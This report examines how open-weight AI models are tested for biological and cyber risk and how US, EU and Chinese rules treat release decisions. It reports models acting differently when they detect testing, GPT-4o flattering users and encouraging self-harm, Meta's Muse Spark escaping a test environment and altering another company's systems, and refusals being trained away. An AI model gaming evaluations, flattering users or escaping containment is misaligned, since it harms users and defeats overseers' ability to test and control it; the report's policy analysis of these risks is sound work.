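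Some developers try to make refusals harder to remove, but Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) found in *A Few Steps Further* that most such defences weaken when an attacker trains the model for longer. Tests that include malicious fine-tuning can understate the danger for a similar reason, because testers must stop before the release date while attackers have no deadline. These tests can also overstate the danger, since few attackers have the staff and methods of a company like OpenAI.

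Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says this has become more common.

### A fault found before launch

Outside testers can catch mistakes that a developer has missed. OpenAI gave SecureBio access to GPT-6.2 Astra, a closed model, on 26 October 2026, three weeks before its release. SecureBio tested versions with both trained refusals and classifiers (filters on OpenAI's servers that block dangerous biology), versions with only the refusals, and versions with neither.

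SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) includes a test in which the model has to get round the checks that DNA manufacturers use to spot dangerous orders. With the classifiers off, the model refused only 2.1% of requests, whereas comparable versions of earlier models had refused them all. Sometimes it replaced the dangerous DNA sequence with a harmless one and kept helping, although a user could have applied the same advice to the dangerous sequence.

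SecureBio told OpenAI on 30 October. A week later OpenAI supplied a new version, which refused every request. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so ordinary users would probably have been safe even without the new version. But attackers sometimes get past classifiers, and OpenAI can switch them off for trusted customers.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses two OpenAI releases to show that a company can't fully withdraw a faulty model once its weights are public. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and went back to the old one. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. If OpenAI had published the faulty GPT-4o's weights,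 the model's faulty refusals would have been the only safeguard left, and a repaired version would not have replaced the copies already downloaded.

The version with neither protection scored 69.8% on the same test. That result is more useful for a decision about weights, because users can train away even repaired refusals. With the classifiers off, the model also scored about 61% on the VCT, compared with about 22% for experts. It did equally well on a revised VCT designed to resist shortcuts, so they probably don't explain its score.

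### How mature is the field?

Most researchers who have commented on these methods think they need a lot more work. Apollo Research has called for a "science of evals". In *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute describes managing open-weight risks as a new field in which no current method can guarantee safety. It still considers the two most important techniques available to be full-access audits, in which testers can modify the model as an attacker would, and keeping harmful material out of the training data. Casper and colleagues, some of whom work at the institute, list 16 unsolved technical problems.

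Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder. The METR post explains part of the reason. Companies could once argue that a model was safe because it did worse than experts on biology benchmarks. Models now do better than the experts, so benchmarks alone can't show whether a model is safe, and the author thinks that even randomised trials should be only part of the evidence.

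Some critics see the weakness of the evidence as a reason not to base rules on it. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) advises policymakers against requiring assessments that lack a valid theory or rigorous methods, and recommends building more precise accounts of how AI could lead to physical harm. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) is more favourable to benchmarks. It recommends that each benchmark state what it does and does not measure, but prefers benchmarks to judging a model by the computing power behind it, which is a much less direct sign of danger.

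Imperfect tests can still be useful. Low scores are reassuring, and SecureBio found a serious fault in only four days. Even the inconclusive laboratory trial reduced disagreement about biological risk. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, about five times the actual figure. Their risk estimates moved closer together after they saw the results and one another's forecasts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*

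Ambiguous results can also justify precautions. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with its ASL-3 safeguards, saying that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". These safeguards are meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological or similar weapons. Ho and Berg thought this decision largely justified, although they saw no strong evidence that such models enabled amateurs to build bioweapons. Several other companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 after their tests failed to rule out that the models could give such help.

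A developer of open-weight models can't respond to equally inconclusive tests in the same way. It must either withhold the weights or publish them without the safeguards that run on its servers.

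## Do governments have enough evidence to restrict or permit releases?

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 asked for advice on AI models whose weights anyone can download. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, received 332 public comments and responded in July 2024 with *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. It considered three options: restrict the availability of weights, keep evaluating the models and build the capacity to respond to specific risks, or accept and promote openness. NTIA recommended the second, concluding that the evidence did not show either that restrictions were warranted or that they would never be appropriate.

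In practice this favoured openness, because developers could keep publishing weights until the government found stronger evidence. To look for that evidence, NTIA proposed that officials keep a list of risks, including unlikely ones. For each risk, they would choose indicators, set a threshold for each, and plan possible responses. To assess weapons risks, for example, evaluators would track what knowledge and materials a person needs and how far AI reduces those needs. If an indicator crossed its threshold, officials would consider acting but would not have to. They could forbid publishing the weights but allow hosted access, or control the physical materials instead of the weights. NTIA would restrict weights only where the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits.

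NTIA acknowledged that, under this plan, evidence that would justify a restriction may appear only after someone has built or released a model with the dangerous ability. It therefore proposed testing the leading closed models, since open models tend to reach the same abilities later. It also warned against relying on size to decide which models deserve attention. Meta's Llama 3 8B was too small to meet the executive order's definition of a dual-use model, yet it beat the much larger Llama 2 70B on a number of benchmarks.

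NTIA assessed the models available in mid-2024. Models have since become much better at biology tests and at hacking, which strengthens the case for restrictions. But the largest laboratory trial with novices was inconclusive, and officials still lack a direct measure of how much releasing a model's weights would increase the danger.

### US policy since 2023

Executive Order 14110 also required developers of the largest models to give the government their safety test results. It gave officials no power to stop a release because of those results, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. His AI Action Plan, published that July, encouraged open-weight models as a strategic asset for the United States and left the decision to release them with developers. It also gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, the job of evaluating frontier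 models for national security risks. CAISI is part of NIST, the federal standards agency.

The institute drafted guidance on misuse in 2024 and revised it in January 2025. It advises developers to identify threats, measure how much a model could help with them, consider marginal risk, and manage the risk before deployment. The guidance is voluntary, so it does not stop a developer from releasing a model after a bad test result.

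In June 2026, the administration moved towards earlier checks with an executive order calling for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Heath (2026) criticised the order in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* for relying on broad executive discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking.

The government soon used a more coercive method. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not verify every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. It restored them on 1 July. Anthropic could disable the models only because it hosted them itself. Khawam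 argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of published weights, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

The early-access framework apparently does not cover open-weight models. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributes this partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association to prevent restrictions on Chinese open models. Outsiders cannot easily confirm the exclusion. As of mid-October, the administration had not published the framework, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, listed which models it covers as an unanswered question.

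MacCarthy's best example of the problem is Meta's Muse Spark. Version 1.1, a closed model, got onto the internet during cybersecurity testing because an outside testing company had misconfigured the test environment, and it altered another company's systems. Meta disclosed this in August 2026, when it was also planning to publish the weights of version 1.2. If the exclusion is real, the government could ask to examine version 1.1, which Meta can switch off, but not version 1.2, which Meta could not withdraw once its weights were published.

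In late September the White House announced another executive order and an accord with industry (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Six frontier developers joined the accord. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead the new "Super Intelligence Force" responsible for AI. Under the plan, the director may let industry leaders set up their own body for safety and security standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). The task force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. An auditor's ability to tell a company that its tests are poor does not amount to authority to stop a release.

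### The bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would give the US government authority to restrict or permit releases. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating advanced models.

| Proposal | Who would test | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators working inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous |
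| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | The government could block dangerous models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards |

None of the three bills was law in early December 2026, and only the SAFE AI Act had a Republican backer. The FRONTIER Act has changed a good deal since its July version, which would have required large developers to publish their own thresholds for catastrophic risk and given the regulator 180 days to write minimum requirements, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). The July version would also have displaced frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a forum post. The revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place,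 as do the other two.

The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders almost immediately, while most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the emergency power as meant for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Tests on unpublished weights would rarely meet that standard, because they can show that a model might help with an attack but seldom that anyone is about to attempt one. The danger might be easier to demonstrate after publication, but an order would then be too late to prevent the release.

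Public opinion may help the bills. That week Transformer, Hashim and colleagues' publication, released a poll which found that voters want the next president to support an AI slowdown, although this is not the same as supporting tests before release.

### California, Europe and China

California nearly made test results binding with SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before releasing one, a developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The bill would have prohibited release if the risk was unreasonable. It set no failing score, so developers, and eventually courts, would have had to decide which results showed unreasonable risk. Newsom objected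 that the bill selected models by their cost and size without considering where people would use them. He also wanted rules based on an empirical study of how AI was developing.

A year later he signed SB 53, which is narrower. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessments. The state cannot veto a release, but it can seek a fine if a company breaks its own framework. A test result can therefore block the release of weights only if the company has committed to that in its framework, which it can revise.

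SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the state laws generally define an incident as involving actual harm, though they also cover models that deceive their developers to evade control. Reports of harm can help a company repair a hosted model, but they come too late to stop a release of weights. SB 53 does not require anyone outside the company to check its tests. Of the California, New York and Illinois laws, only the Illinois one requires third-party audits, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal: Unpacking the Great American AI Act*.

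The European Union's AI Act requires more testing. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The law presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations fall into this category. Open-source developers are exempt from some documentation duties, but not if their model has systemic risk, and publishing such a model's weights doesn't excuse them from testing it.

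The EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) sets out one way to comply. Before putting a model on the market, companies that sign the code must decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, evaluate the model, and give the AI Office a report. They then decide for themselves whether to proceed. The European Commission can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine it if it refuses. Test evidence can therefore block a release in the EU, but no particular score does so automatically.

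The Code also exempts a company from protecting a model against theft if the model is less capable than one whose weights are already public. This is sensible for a single model, since a thief would gain little, but each more capable open release raises the capability level below which companies may relax their security. Signing is optional, and Meta, which had done more than any other American company to popularise open weights, refused.

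China's binding rules mainly cover AI services offered to the public. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to carry out a security assessment if the service could influence public opinion, and much of the testing concerns the content it produces. This duty applies to the service, so it does not restrict publishing weights for others to run. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which official bodies revised in September 2025, addresses misuse for weapons, loss of control and the risks of open-source models, but it is guidance and does not specify a result that would prohibit a release. This leaves much of the decision to companies, including DeepSeek, which now requires a committee to approve its more capable open releases.

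### Who has to prove what?

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in the open-weight developer Mistral, campaigned against SB 1047. It argues that governments should punish harmful uses of AI instead of regulating how models are developed, and should base policy on evidence of marginal risk. It also says that developers of general-purpose technology cannot foresee everything others will do with it, and that compliance costs fall hardest on start-ups. Uncertain tests strengthen these objections, because a small company could lose its main product over a high score on a written biology test even if the model would never have helped anyone in a laboratory.

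Not every alarming result is proof of danger. MacCarthy describes how Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model, with its guardrails removed, how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered. The answer shows that the model no longer refused, but not that the instructions would have worked or that the user couldn't have found them elsewhere.

Punishing misuse is less effective against the worst risks. It works if the police can find the culprit, the threat of punishment deters others, and the damage is limited. A pandemic might meet none of these conditions. Evidence of real harm from public weights would also come too late to inform the decision to release them.

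Other opponents of restrictions say that a ban would not work. MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who argues that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so a US ban would stop only law-abiding Americans. MacCarthy replies that most people get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on rented servers, and the government can regulate both. NTIA's analysis partly supports him, because large and heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres. But NTIA also points out that Mistral published one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party can control it. A ban could make a dangerous model much less convenient to use without keeping it from a determined attacker. It would work better before publication, when the government would have to stop only one company.

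MacCarthy also rejects the claim that safety reviews of open models are pointless because users can remove the guardrails. He answers that attackers can strip safeguards from closed models too, for instance by fine-tuning them. This understates the difference between open and closed models, because a company can monitor fine-tuning on its own servers. A better answer is that reviewers can test the model after removing its guardrails, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

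In the United States, courts may ultimately decide the burden of proof for restricting releases. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech but recommends including free-speech protections in any licensing system. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. A regulator could have trouble defending a ban based on ambiguous test scores.

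Much of the dispute is easier to resolve if the burden of producing evidence is separated from the burden of justifying a ban. It makes sense for the developer to produce the evidence, because before publication only the developer and those it gives access can test the model. A ban harms everyone who would have used the model, so the government can reasonably be expected to justify it. NTIA took roughly this position, supporting compulsory audits and disclosure where appropriate but wanting significant evidence of risk before any restriction on weights.

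### An estimate in deaths

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tried to weigh the costs and benefits directly in 2025. He considered open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons, and estimated that releasing such models would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. Most of the total comes from a small chance of a very large disaster. COVID-19 killed around 30 million people, so an increase of 0.1 percentage points in the yearly chance of a similar pandemic would mean

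0.001 × 30,000,000 = 30,000 expected deaths a year

Greenblatt thought the increase would be somewhat larger than this, and that one publicised attack might inspire others. Valuing each life at $1 million to $10 million, he estimated the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. He doubted that the ordinary benefits of open weights were that large.

He nevertheless thought releasing these models would probably do more good than harm. Open weights let researchers outside the AI companies study and modify advanced models, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. Both effects could reduce the risk of AI systems escaping human control, which he considered a much greater danger. He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expected takeover and other AI-related causes to kill perhaps 20% of humanity. He did not campaign for such releases because the benefits were so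 uncertain. He also advised people mainly worried about takeover not to campaign against them.

The conclusion depends on a very small effect that nobody has measured. Twenty per cent of eight billion people is 1.6 billion, so a year of open releases would offset 100,000 deaths if it reduced that toll by one part in 16,000. If it increased the toll by the same fraction, for example by helping more companies build dangerous systems, it would add another 100,000 deaths, a possibility Greenblatt acknowledged. The estimate of 100,000 deaths is also uncertain, since it depends heavily on how many reasonably competent people want to cause a pandemic, which tests of the model cannot measure.

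Safety research may not need companies to publish their largest models. One objection to Greenblatt's argument is that safety researchers had made little use of DeepSeek's largest open models and mostly worked with smaller ones, which are cheaper to run. Companies could also give outside researchers deeper access to closed models, which Greenblatt agreed would make open weights less valuable. He expected large open models to become more useful to researchers as the software for working with them improved.

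Open models benefit defenders most clearly in cybersecurity. A bank can use one to search its private code for flaws without sending the code to another company, and one repair can protect every customer. Attackers can use the same model, so whether defenders gain more than attackers depends on how quickly they install repairs. In biology, an open model might help researchers design a vaccine, but people would still have to test, manufacture and distribute it while the disease spread. A government could therefore reasonably demand more evidence before restricting a model because it can hack than before restricting one because it could help someone make a pandemic virus.

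### How much time a delay buys

NTIA used the term "policymaking runway" for the time between a leading closed model gaining an ability and open models gaining it. A 2026 comparison estimated this lag using 17 benchmarks and about 110 data points. For a series of scores on each benchmark, it counted the months between the first closed model and the first open model to reach each score. Open models were about four to six months behind on public benchmarks, but eight to ten months behind on those with private questions. The private figure is probably more accurate, since developers can train on public questions. The lag was shortest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and had grown since.

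These benchmarks cover general skills such as mathematics and programming, so the lag for dangerous abilities could differ. Outside companies hosting the open models may also have run them imperfectly, which would make the lag look longer than it was.

The lag between closed and open models limits what a government gains by blocking one release. If the model is as capable as the best closed ones, a block might delay public access to those abilities by eight to ten months, or less if another open developer is close behind. If it only matches the best open models, a block would cause almost no delay. Even a few months could be useful if software companies used them to repair flaws or DNA manufacturers used them to improve their checks on dangerous orders, but without such preparations a block mostly postpones the danger.

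The lag between closed and open models also gives governments warning without requiring them to block releases. Anthropic reported Claude Mythos Preview's hacking abilities in April 2026. If open models trailed by eight to ten months in hacking too, comparable weights would become public between December 2026 and February 2027. Officials who tested the closed model in April could have used that time to prepare and to decide what result would justify stopping an open release. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start until 18 months after the bill became law, about twice as long as the lag.
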